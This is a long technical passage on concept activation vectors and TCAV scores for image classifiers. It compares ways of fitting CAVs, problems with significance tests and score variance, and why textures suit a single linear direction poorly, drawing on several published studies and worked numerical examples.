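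Differences of scale cause a similar problem. Suppose a concept raises two units equally and the classifier gives them equal weights, so the concept's effect and the classifier's normal point in the same direction. If unit 1's activations become ten times as large, the concept's effect becomes (10, 1), but the classifier needs only a tenth of the weight on unit 1 to get the same result. Its normal becomes (0.1, 1), which is about 79 degrees from the concept's effect. The proof by Pahde and colleagues covers logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. They add that people who compute CAVs commonly don't put activations on a common scale first.

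### Subtracting averages instead

The difference-of-means CAV, used in the earlier example about close-ups, avoids both problems because it needs no classifier. It is the average of the activations over *P* minus their average over *N*. In the table above, the averages are (3.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 2.5), so the difference is (1, 0), which is the concept's direction. Contrast cancels because its average is the same in both groups.

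Pahde and colleagues fit the concept direction by predicting the activations from the concept label, rather than the label from the activations. They call the result a pattern-CAV. The idea comes from neuroimaging, where researchers had found that the weights of a classifier fitted to brain recordings mix the signal with whatever helps to cancel noise. With yes-or-no labels, the pattern-CAV is the difference between the average activations for examples with the concept and for those without it. *FastCAV* also uses averages instead of training a classifier, mainly for speed.

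Pahde and colleagues tested their proposal on concepts whose true direction they could measure. They took pairs of images that differed only in the concept and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The concepts were a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and parts of cartoon birds from a synthetic dataset called FunnyBirds. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the difference-of-means CAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's normal in all 13 convolutional layers for all three datasets, even though the SVM separated the images better. This advantage in direction isn't limited to concepts that occupy one spot, since brightness is a global visual feature.

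However, this comparison favours the difference-of-means CAV by construction. The average of many paired differences is itself a difference between two averages, so the method estimates almost the same quantity as the yardstick. The yardstick is still reasonable because it matches what TCAV is supposed to measure, but tests that use the CAVs are more informative.

Pahde and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of bird, each defined by one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. All other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. With difference-of-means CAVs, the TCAV scores for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far as possible from the neutral value of 0.5. With classifier-based CAVs they were closer to 0.5, even though most of those classifiers exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on new images. For some wing concepts in VGG16, negative contributions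 from irrelevant regions outweighed the positive ones from the wing and made the overall sensitivity negative, the same reversal as in the two-unit example. In ResNet-18 every method got a perfect result, apparently because the sensitivity was positive across the whole grid. However, the measure records only the distance from 0.5, so a CAV that was consistently backwards would also get a perfect result.

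In the other test, Pahde and colleagues trained networks that relied on the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut, then fine-tuned them with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV to remove that reliance. The better the CAV, the less the artefact should affect the corrected network's predictions. The table gives accuracy on test images that all contain the artefact. The middle column shows the best of four classifier-based CAVs in each case.

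| Artefact | Network | No correction | Best classifier-based CAV | Difference-of-means CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| | Vision Transformer | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| | ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
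| | Vision Transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gain is very large for timestamps in VGG16 and modest or absent elsewhere. The type of CAV made almost no difference for a real artefact, sticking plasters in skin photographs. Difference-of-means CAVs look like the safer default on this evidence, but not every published score from an SVM is necessarily badly wrong.

### Accuracy as evidence about a CAV

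The usual check on a CAV is the classifier's accuracy on held-out images of both kinds. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues focused on CAVs with at least 90 per cent held-out accuracy. In their small network for the Elements dataset, colour CAVs easily passed this threshold at every layer, but shapes and textures were harder to classify in an early layer, and they left that layer out of the analysis.

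High accuracy is harder to interpret than low accuracy, which is a useful warning about a CAV. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) examined this problem with 148 concepts from Broden, all of them objects such as "car", "dog" and "building". They trained classifiers on activations from a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, and tested the classifiers on 200 other images.

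All 148 concepts were perfectly separable on the training images, as is almost inevitable with so many dimensions. A flat boundary can nearly always divide a hundred points in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, however the points are labelled, so a hundred randomly labelled photographs would be separable too. For the same reason, a huge number of different boundaries fit the training images equally well, and details of the fitting procedure determine which one is found. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that two common optimisation methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, can produce noticeably different weights for the same images.

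Held-out accuracy is a stricter test, and the researchers examined it using classifiers deliberately trained on the wrong images. They first trained an ordinary classifier for a concept such as "horse", then collected 50 photographs without horses that it mistakenly classified as containing one. They trained a second classifier to tell these false positives, labelled as horses, from ordinary negatives, so it never saw a real horse in training. Tested on real pictures with and without the concept, these second classifiers averaged 74 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary ones and 50 per cent for guessing.

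The CAVs from the two classifiers also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary classifier's accuracy comes from what accompanies the concept, such as pasture around a horse, and that accuracy alone is no evidence that a CAV represents its label. When they subtracted the shared component from the CAV for "car", roads and vegetation became much less prominent in pictures generated from it.

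The experiment is stronger evidence for the conclusion about accuracy than for the estimate of how much is spurious. The false positives came from the ordinary classifier, so a classifier trained on them was bound to resemble it to some extent. False positives may also share real features with the concept. For a horse concept, a classifier trained on cows could learn about four legs and brown coats, which horses also have, as well as about pasture.

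### Other probes and other measures

In this literature, a probe is any simple model fitted to activations to find a concept. Besides the ordinary classifier and the difference of means, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried a segmentation probe, which needs an outline of the concept in each training image. It learns weights that give high contributions at positions inside the outline and low contributions outside it. A "mixed" probe averages the directions of the classifier and the segmentation probe, and a "joint" probe trains for both objectives at once.

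They also proposed three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random scenes, so that pasture no longer helps to identify a horse. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside its outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the result changes after flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or swapping the background. The table below gives the main results for flattened CAVs, in per cent.

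| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Difference of means | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Mixed | 83.1 | 57.1 | 19.3 |
| Joint | 81.5 | 54.4 | 14.7 |

When the backgrounds are replaced, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 83 per cent to 55, close to chance. Part of the fall may come from the editing, because pasted backgrounds look unnatural and some of the objects are small. But the segmentation probe loses only about four points on the same pictures, which suggests that most of the classifier's loss comes from its dependence on the surroundings. Pooled CAVs did somewhat better on most of these measures.

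The robustness figures are less useful because a CAV that represents nothing can also score highly. Every probe scored above 0.9 out of 1, but a random direction would score above 0.99, since in a space with this many dimensions it is nearly at right angles to almost any change.

Difference-of-means CAVs do slightly worse than the ordinary classifier on all three measures in the table. This seems to contradict Pahde and colleagues, but the two studies tested different weaknesses. Subtracting averages removes noise that is equally common in both sets, but not a feature that regularly accompanies the concept, because that feature is more common in *P*. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give the example of a spurious feature present in 99 of 100 concept images. The one image without it barely changes the average, but a classifier can shift its boundary to accommodate that image. Consistent with this,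 classifiers became more accurate as the training set grew from 10 to 250 images per group, while difference-of-means CAVs did not. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend averages when images are scarce and classifiers when they are plentiful.

The two-unit example shows the same trade-off if the striped photographs also have more contrast, by one unit on average, as bold patterns in DTD might compared with ordinary photographs. The difference of means becomes (2, 1) instead of (1, 0), and with the earlier gradient the sensitivity is 0.89 instead of 0.5. The sign is right, but the result attributes some of the effect of contrast to stripes. The classifier's normal is still (1, −1)/√2 and still gives the wrong sign. For a class whose logit falls with contrast, the difference of means could get the sign wrong instead.

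In practice the choice may matter less than these examples suggest. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the two types of CAV surprisingly similar in ResNet-50, and pictures generated from them were usually indistinguishable. This may be because a hundred images contain too little information about the noise for a classifier to cancel it the way the two-unit classifier does.

A CAV contaminated by backgrounds can still carry much of the intended concept. When TCAV scores for the concept "dog" were computed for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, about 70 per cent of the sensitivities for dog breeds were positive with every type of probe. For most other classes, the figure was near 50 per cent.

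All 148 concepts were objects with an outline, so these numbers do not transfer directly to textures. A DTD photograph has no background to replace, and an outline around the whole frame would give a segmentation probe no information about location. A comparable test for textures would train the CAV on DTD and then check whether it separates striped shirts, awnings and animals from similar ones without stripes. Segmentation probes do tend towards an object's texture, because they have to match the whole outline, and a surface is present at nearly every position inside it while a part such as a wheel is present at only a few. For "car", the segmentation probe picked out shiny metal, while the ordinary classifier responded to wheels and road.

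### Looking at what a CAV responds to

Kim and colleagues proposed two visual checks. In the simpler one, the analyst takes pictures that were not used to train the CAV and sorts them by the cosine similarity between their activations and **v**. The pinstripes that ranked highest for "chief executive" came from this check. Kim and colleagues also used the same check to sort pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", and the top three all showed women wearing ties.

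Sorting pictures by their similarity to a CAV can reveal a problem only if the collection includes pictures that expose it. If every striped picture in the collection is also a close-up, a CAV for close-ups and a CAV for stripes will put much the same pictures at the top. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found top-ranked pictures less effective for spotting spurious features than the other visualisations they tried. They also cite a recommendation to look at pictures from the whole range of similarities, since the extremes may not be typical.

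The second check creates a picture by starting from a random image and repeatedly changing its pixels so that the activations point more strongly along **v**, a technique related to DeepDream. Kim and colleagues showed recognisable patterns for a knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' pictures for boats also contained water, and those for horses contained grass or hay. These unwanted surroundings were stronger with ordinary classifiers than with segmentation probes.

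Generated pictures also show how a concept changes with depth. In *Explaining Explainability*, the pictures for "car" contain box-like shapes in the earlier layers and whole sections of cars in later ones. This check is attractive for textures because a repeating pattern is easy to recognise in a distorted image, but a viewer who knows the label may see knitting because they expect to. A fairer version would have people match unlabelled pictures to a list of textures. Failing to see an unwanted feature is also weak evidence that the direction excludes it, since a property such as "no object in the frame" would be hard to see in any abstract pattern.

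### Entanglement in the Elements dataset

Even a well-fitted CAV can encode two concepts if the network itself associates them. To study such entanglement, Nicolson and colleagues used their Elements dataset. In its simple version, every object has one of three colours, four shapes and three textures (spots, stripes or a solid fill). Because a program generates the pictures, the researchers could decide which properties went together in the network's own training data. They made three versions and trained a small convolutional network on each:

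- In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely.
- In the second, triangles were the only red objects, although triangles could also be blue or green.
- In the third, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept. No set of concept images could have separated them in the third network, because nothing required the network to represent colour and shape separately.

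Nicolson and colleagues computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends on texture and shape, not colour. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored highly across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. The second network correctly recognised all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so the researchers thought it was unlikely to be using redness. They attribute the misleading score for "red" to the overlap between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle".

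Perfect accuracy can't rule out another explanation. In the second version of the dataset, every red object is a triangle, so the network may have used redness as a small extra clue without needing it. In that case the TCAV score would be correct, and only the assumption that the network ignores colour would be wrong. To help decide between the two explanations, an analyst could show the network red striped squares, which never occurred in its training data, and check whether the logit for "striped triangles" rises. Either way, the analyst can't tell from a high score for "red" whether colour itself matters.

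Concepts that exclude each other gave the opposite pattern. An object in Elements has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours tended to point away from each other, so the CAV for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". The effect was weaker in the standard version of the dataset, which has six colours. Nicolson and colleagues think this pattern is unlikely with natural photographs, where a set of concepts seldom covers every possibility without overlap.

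In their appendix, Nicolson and colleagues repeated the comparison for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The associations were less clear-cut but sensible. For example, the CAV for "field" was most similar to those for "grass" and "earth". They also tested whether CAVs for textures keep their meaning from one layer to the next. They added the CAV for "striped", "lined" or "dotted" to the activations in one layer, ran the network forward to a later layer, and compared the result with adding that layer's own CAV directly. The two never matched, so a CAV for "striped" is specific to the layer in which the analyst fitted it. The discrepancy was smaller than for CAVs trained on random images, which shows that the layers had something in common, but even a vector optimised to match left some error. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that each layer represents different components of the concept.

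The same study gives a more direct test for entanglement than comparing two CAVs. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second concept if images containing the second concept have higher values of **v** · **a**(*x*) than images without it. In the first Elements network, pictures of triangles scored no higher along the CAV for "red" than random pictures did, while in the other two networks they scored higher. This test would also be a quick check on framing in DTD. The analyst would compute **v** · **a**(*x*) for the "striped" CAV on dotted, woven and marbled close-ups and on random photographs. If the close-ups score higher despite having no stripes, the CAV encodes something that DTD's photographs share besides the pattern.

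## From direction to score, and the significance test

A CAV is specific to a layer but not to a class, so the "striped" CAV is the same whether the analyst is studying zebras or fire engines. The class comes in through the gradient of its logit. TCAV combines the CAV and this gradient into a single number between 0 and 1, a step that discards more information than it might seem to.

### Sensitivity and score

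The conceptual sensitivity of an image *x*, written *S*(*x*) from here on, is **g**(*x*) · **v**, the gradient of the class logit times the CAV. Kim and colleagues turn the sensitivities of all the images in a class into its score:

TCAV score = (number of class images with *S*(*x*) > 0) ÷ (number of class images)

Take a layer with only two activations, the CAV (0.6, 0.8), and five photographs of zebras with invented gradients.

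| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| C | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
| E | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 + 0 = 0.06 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. If the gradient for photograph C were ten times as large, its sensitivity would be 20 and the score would still be 0.8. Photograph E counts as much as C, although its logit is about 33 times less sensitive. The score measures how often a little more of the concept raises the logit, not by how much. It can be high even when the average sensitivity is negative. If the gradient for photograph B were (20, −20), its sensitivity would be −4, which would make the average negative but leave the score at 0.8.

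TCAV counts the signs of sensitivities because, as *Best of both worlds* (2021) explains, their scale is arbitrary. A sensitivity of 2 may be large in one layer and trivial in another. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead, and some later work does. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of how concepts affect text classifiers, uses the raw sensitivity, and Captum's *TCAV NLP* tutorial describes software that can aggregate either signs or magnitudes.

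### A small addition is not a contribution

Conceptual sensitivity measures how a network's output would change if someone added stripes to a picture. *Best of both worlds* warns that a high sensitivity shows only that the gradient lines up with the CAV, not how much the concept contributed to the decision. When the network's response to stripes has leveled off, adding more barely changes the output, so sensitivity can be low even if the stripes already in the picture contributed a lot.

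Suppose the zebra logit depends on the amount of stripes *s* as 10*s*/(1 + *s*), which rises steeply at first and then flattens out towards 10. The sensitivity to stripes is the rate of change, 10/(1 + *s*)². In a photograph where the stripes are in deep shadow and *s* is 0, stripes contribute nothing to the logit, but the sensitivity is 10. In a photograph where *s* is 4, stripes contribute 8, but the sensitivity is lower, at 0.4.

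TCAV uses only the sign, so both photographs would count in favour of stripes. But if the curve bends slightly downwards at the far end, perhaps because stripes that fill the picture look more like fabric than like an animal, the most heavily striped zebras would count against the concept, even though their logits would fall sharply without it. One remedy is to take a step of a definite size along the CAV. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) does this in its variant, RCAV, but the user has to choose the step size. Another remedy is integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a blank baseline to the picture.

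A class's logit can rise while its probability falls, because softmax probabilities depend on all the logits. If extra stripes raise the zebra logit by 1 and the tiger logit by 3, the sensitivity for "zebra" is positive, but the probability of "zebra" can fall.

### Where the score can only be 0 or 1

In ResNet-50, only an average over 49 positions and a weighted sum come between the last convolutional layer and the logits. Raising the activation of channel *c* at position *p* by one unit therefore raises the logit of class *k* by *w*(*k*, *c*)/49, where *w*(*k*, *c*) is the weight that links the channel to the class. No activation appears in that expression. The gradient is the same for every image, and so is the sensitivity:

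*S* = (1/49) × Σ over *p* and *c* of *w*(*k*, *c*) × *v*(*p*, *c*)

For any single CAV at this layer, either all the zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity or none does, so the TCAV score is 1 or 0. The photographs do not affect the result.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *E-TCAV* for any layer followed only by a weighted sum plus a constant. They use the result to save computing time, using the end of the network in place of the layers just before it. The effect also appears in their measurements. They trained networks to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and tested whether neckties counted towards "not blond", using 30 CAVs per layer. With an SVM, the scores in the last convolutional block of Inception-v3 averaged 0.533, with a standard deviation of 0.507, which is exactly what 16 ones and 14 zeros produce. In the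 last block of ResNet-50 the figures were 0.967 and 0.183, which fit 29 ones and one zero.

An average of 0.53 at such a layer means that the fitted direction came out on the positive side in 16 runs and on the negative side in 14, not that neckties matter for about half the people. The score also cannot rank concepts that all reach 1, but the sensitivities still can, because every CAV has length 1.

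For a flattened CAV, the formula sums over all positions with the same *w*(*k*, *c*), so only the total of a channel's 49 weights affects the result. How the CAV spreads that total across positions makes no difference, which suits textures.

Earlier layers are separated from the output by rectifiers, which set negative numbers to zero, so the gradient depends on which units an image activates. The derivative along the concept direction can therefore be positive for some photographs of a class and negative for others, which allows scores between 0 and 1.

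### The significance test

Any two piles of photographs yield a CAV, and any CAV yields a score, which may well be 1. To guard against meaningless results, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set of negatives. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the resulting scores, with the hypothesis that the true average is 0.5. The test statistic is

*t* = (average score − 0.5) ÷ (standard deviation of the scores ÷ √number of runs)

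If the test rejects the null hypothesis that the TCAV score is 0.5, the TCAV paper regards the concept as related to the class. The paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With the paper's two hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

The neutral value is 0.5 because scores from random directions should average 0.5. A CAV from random set 1 to random set 2 is as likely as its exact opposite, and reversing a CAV changes a score of 0.9 to 0.1, provided no sensitivity is exactly zero.

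At a middle layer of GoogLeNet, some CAVs for "dotted" gave misleadingly high scores for "zebra". The significance test eliminated them, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

A TCAV score can differ significantly from 0.5 even when the difference is small. If 500 runs have an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.15, *t* is about 3 and the concept passes the test. With ten runs and the same average and standard deviation, *t* is about 0.4 and it fails. The correction for two hypotheses is also modest. An analyst who tries ten concepts at ten layers runs 100 tests, and at a threshold of 0.025 should expect two or three false positives even if the test works perfectly.

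Later studies often replace the assumed value of 0.5 with a measured one. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) repeatedly trains CAVs between two random sets, then uses a t-test to compare their scores with those of the concept CAVs. *Explaining Explainability* does much the same, using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and a significance threshold of 0.01. The average score of the random CAVs serves as the neutral point and is often very close to 0.5.

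### What the repeated runs hold fixed

Each of the 500 runs uses new negatives but the same concept photographs. If all the striped photographs are close-ups, all 500 CAVs point towards close-ups as well as stripes, and the scores will agree partly for that reason. Passing the test shows that the result doesn't depend on which random photographs served as negatives, but not whether it depends on the choice of concept images. For "dalmatian", "dotted" from DTD and "spotted" from an image search could both pass, one with a score near 0 and the other with a score near 1. To check the effect of the concept images, an analyst has to redraw them too, or repeat the analysis with a collection from another source.

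Holding the concept images fixed also undermines the test on its own terms. Suppose the "concept" is just another pile of random photographs, as large as each set of negatives, and the analyst uses difference-of-means CAVs at a layer where every class image has the same gradient **g**. Apart from its scale, the sensitivity in each run is

**g** · (average of the concept images) − **g** · (average of the negatives)

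Only the second term changes from run to run. The first is set by a single random draw, which typically leaves it off-centre by about as much as the second term varies. If it is off by one standard deviation, the sensitivity is positive in about 84 per cent of runs. After 500 runs, an average score of 0.84 is more than 20 standard errors from 0.5. A much smaller offset would also be enough to pass the test, and on these assumptions about nine in ten random piles would pass at a threshold of 0.025.

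In line with this calculation, *Robust Semantic Interpretability* reports that TCAV's t-test had a false positive rate of 100 per cent for the concepts the paper considers. The paper's explanation is that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary, and that those scores don't follow the normal distribution the test assumes.

RCAV uses a permutation test instead. It shuffles the labels "concept" and "random" among the images, fits a new direction, and repeats this up to 500 times. Each shuffle creates a different false concept, so the spread of the results includes chance variation in which images make up the concept. The false positive rate on the same concepts was 0 per cent. Such extreme rates may not hold for other concepts. A test that never finds anything would also have no false positives, so the rate is informative only alongside evidence that the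 test detects real concepts.

Comparing a concept with random CAVs only partly solves the problem. The random CAVs vary as much as they should, but a t-test still compares two averages, so with enough runs it will detect a difference between the average random set of photographs and a single set whose scores are unusual by chance. A better test would treat many random sets as concepts, average the scores for each over the same number of runs, and see where the real concept's average falls among them.

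No version of the test based on single scores can work at the end of the network, because every shuffled direction scores 0 or 1 there and chance alone produces a 1 half the time. The test has to use the size of the sensitivity instead.

### Does adding random images stabilise the score?

The runs differ because each draws different negatives, so a natural remedy is to use more of them in each run. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much this helps. They hold the concept images fixed, let the number of random negatives, *N*, grow, and measure a CAV's variability as the sum of the variances of its entries.

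When the CAV is a difference of means, the negatives enter only through their average, so the CAV's variance is proportional to 1/*N* for *N* independently drawn random images. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the same rate holds for CAVs from logistic regression, assuming among other things that the fitted weights converge and that random images surround the concept's average in every direction. The conceptual sensitivity of an image is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance falls at the same rate.

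They checked this with "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50, using between 10 and 300 random images per CAV and 50 CAVs at each size. They also tested other image classifiers and models for tabular data, text, and images combined with text. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/*N* throughout, but the variance of the TCAV scores often fell at first and then stopped falling.

They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is at or near zero, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. For example, 100 zebra photographs might include 60 whose sensitivity is always positive, 20 whose sensitivity is always negative and 20 that are borderline. If the borderline photographs have similar gradients, they flip together, and the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 no matter how precise the CAV becomes.

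*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the same effect. It assumes that an image's sensitivity is normally distributed around a long-run value μ with variance σ²/*N*, where *N* is now the number of images used to fit the CAV. The probability that the sensitivity is positive is then Φ(√*N* × μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. The table gives this probability for some values of μ/σ.

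| μ/σ | *N* = 100 | *N* = 400 | *N* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A yes-or-no result that is positive with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 1/4, when *p* is 0.5. More data shrinks a truly neutral image's sensitivity towards zero, but the sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so the variance stays at 1/4 however many images are used.

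An exactly neutral image should be rare in a real network, so a permanent plateau is probably rare too. The middle row of the table, where the score settles but needs thousands of images to do so, is more realistic. In an experiment on bird photographs, Schnoor and colleagues found that the variance of the ordinary TCAV score kept falling between 40 and 400 images, though generally more slowly than 1/*N*. How soon the score settles depends on how many of the class's images lie close to zero.

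### One large run or many small ones

To get a stable direction, for instance to remove a bias from a network, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend fitting one difference-of-means CAV with as many random images as possible. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the results. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, and it fell as expected when they divided 2,000 random images among more runs.

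Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second recommendation. Dividing a budget of images among several runs makes each run's CAV noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. With μ/σ = 0.1 and 400 images in a single run, the vote for an image is positive with probability 0.98 and has a variance of 0.022. Splitting those images into four runs of 100 lowers the expected average to 0.84 and raises the variance to 0.033. For a neutral image, splitting reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.06 and introduces no bias. Averaging is therefore most useful for images on which the concept has little or no effect. Because the bias depends on the number of images per run, averaged scores from studies that use different numbers aren't directly comparable.

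The way the analyst fits the CAV matters at least as much. In Aslam and colleagues' ImageNet tests of the "stripes" concept on ResNet-50, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.134 with SVM CAVs and 0.047 with difference-of-means CAVs. On skin-lesion photographs it was 0.268 and 0.111, but on a synthetic dataset of geometric shapes the difference-of-means CAVs were no more stable. For neckties in the last block of Inception-v3, where SVM CAVs gave 16 scores of 1 and 14 of 0, all 30 difference-of-means CAVs gave a score of 1. Stable scores can still be wrong, because a CAV that encodes the wrong thing can give the same wrong answer every time.

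### Replacing the vote with a probability

*α-TCAV* proposes fitting one CAV with all the images and making each image's contribution to the score continuous. An image with sensitivity *S* contributes Φ(α*S*), instead of 1 if *S* is positive and 0 otherwise. A very large α restores the original score, and an α near zero makes every contribution close to 0.5.

To choose α, Schnoor and colleagues estimate τ, the standard deviation of each image's sensitivity when the images used to train the CAV are redrawn. Setting α to 1/τ makes each vote the probability that the image's long-run sensitivity is positive, assuming normal noise and a flat prior. A smaller value, 1/(τ√(*s* − 1)), gives the same expected result as averaging *s* separate runs. Under their model, the vote's variance is then never larger than that of the average, and is about a third smaller for a neutral image.

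Suppose that, in the five-zebra example, the two entries of the CAV vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. With α = 1/τ, the votes for photographs A to E become 1.00, 0.24, 1.00, 0.76 and 1.00. The score is still 0.8, but the votes now show that B and D are doubtful. A CAV of (0.8, 0.6), which is well within the noise, would reverse the sign of both.

Photograph E receives a full vote even though its sensitivity is only 0.06, because τ shrinks along with the gradient. Multiplying any photograph's gradient by ten would leave its vote unchanged. A fixed α would make the vote depend on magnitude, but the calibrated version measures confidence in the sign, so it is no better than the original score at measuring how much a concept matters.

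Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on ten visual attributes and ten classes of bird, using a network based on ResNet-18 and redrawing the CAV 250 times in each setting. Ordinary TCAV was consistently the most variable, and the version that imitates five averaged runs was the least variable. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the softened vote may make little difference to an analyst who only wants to know which concepts rank highest.

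In the same experiment, Schnoor and colleagues judged the scores against two reference directions for each attribute. One compared all birds that had the attribute with all that lacked it. The other made this comparison within each species and averaged the results, which reduced the influence of the mix of species. The two references could give considerably different shares of positive images for the same attribute and class. The researchers conclude that smoothing can account for uncertainty in estimating a CAV but can't remove a confounding feature from its direction.

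### The caption experiment

A stable score could still be wrong, and checking it requires a network whose reliance on a concept is known by other means. Kim and colleagues approximated this by varying the share of wrong captions, or noise, in their captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. With no noise, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. With 30 per cent noise, each picture had a 30 per cent chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network could learn to classify the pictures from reliable captions alone, but random captions gave it no useful information.

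The researchers computed TCAV scores for a picture concept, using the class's own images, and for a caption concept. They compared the scores with each network's accuracy on uncaptioned pictures, which should be high if the network relied on the picture.

For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, whatever the noise level, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score. The results for cucumbers were more informative because the networks differed. As noise increased, accuracy without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score for the picture concept. Kim and colleagues describe the match as close, but they show it only in graphs and give no measure of agreement.

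The cucumber result is good evidence that TCAV scores can follow a real change in what a network uses. However, it covers only one class and four networks, and none of the concepts was a texture. The concepts were also easy, because a CAV trained on pictures of cucumbers is close to a CAV for the class itself, and the captions were always in the same place. The measure used to check the scores is rough, since a network that relies mostly on captions may still classify images well without them.

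*Cause and Effect* (2021) gives evidence against TCAV from an experiment with captioned pictures. It trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on pictures in which no dog had the caption "cat", so that caption was expected to count against "dog". But with a linear concept classifier like TCAV's, the sensitivity of "dog" to the caption "cat" was positive for every image tested, which would make the TCAV score 1. The paper concludes that directional derivatives are not a reliable explanation.

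That conclusion is broader than one pair of concept and class can support. The network never saw a dog captioned "cat" in training, so its training did not directly determine its response to one, and the dog logit might really rise. The dog logit could also rise while the cat logit rises faster, which would lower the probability of "dog". Writing "cat" on photographs of dogs and recording both logits would help distinguish between these possibilities and a faulty CAV. Whatever the cause, the score of 1 does not mean that the network learned from its training data to associate cat captions with dogs.

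Kim and colleagues used the networks with 0 and 100 per cent noise in their saliency-map test, in which workers did barely better than guessing. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. Each task showed four pictures with their maps.

In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or chose the wrong one. For cabs, the picture mattered more in both networks, but workers who saw the network trained on reliable captions thought the caption mattered more, and those who saw the other network noticed no difference. The two kinds of map never both led people to the right answer.

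## Why textures strain a single linear direction

The fitting and testing problems described so far affect objects as much as textures, but textures add other difficulties. They have no fixed place in an image, they often differ from one another only in how simple features combine, and they can cover anything from a shirt pocket to the whole frame. Some of the consequences for a CAV follow from the mathematics, while others require measurement.

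### A weight for every position

Near the end of ResNet-50, a flattened CAV has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 weights and a pooled CAV has 2,048. The usual procedure fits either one to 240 pictures, 120 striped and 120 random, so the flattened CAV has about 418 weights per picture and the pooled one has between eight and nine.

These ratios matter because of a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues, 2021) restates it as follows. A linear classifier can separate any labelling of a set of points if there are no more points than weights and the points have no special linear relationship to each other. With twice as many points as weights, it can separate half of the possible labellings. Even a pooled CAV has far fewer training points than weights, so pooling doesn't make perfect training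 accuracy any more informative.

A texture classifier should give the same answer wherever the pattern falls. Farrell and colleagues worked out how many labellings a linear classifier can produce when every shifted copy of a picture must receive the same label as the original, and found that this count depends only on the number of channels. If a set of weights gives every shifted copy of a picture a positive score, the average of those scores is also positive. Because the classifier is linear, that average equals the score of the average of all the copies, in which each channel has its mean value at every position. Weights that separate all the shifted copies must therefore also separate the channel means. Conversely, if some weights separate the channel means, using them at every position separates all the shifted copies.

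The flattened CAV's other 98,304 weights can therefore only encode where things are, which adds nothing to a classifier that ignores position. With 240 pictures, the fitting procedure can still use these weights to fit chance differences, for instance if the striped photographs happen to be brighter along the top.

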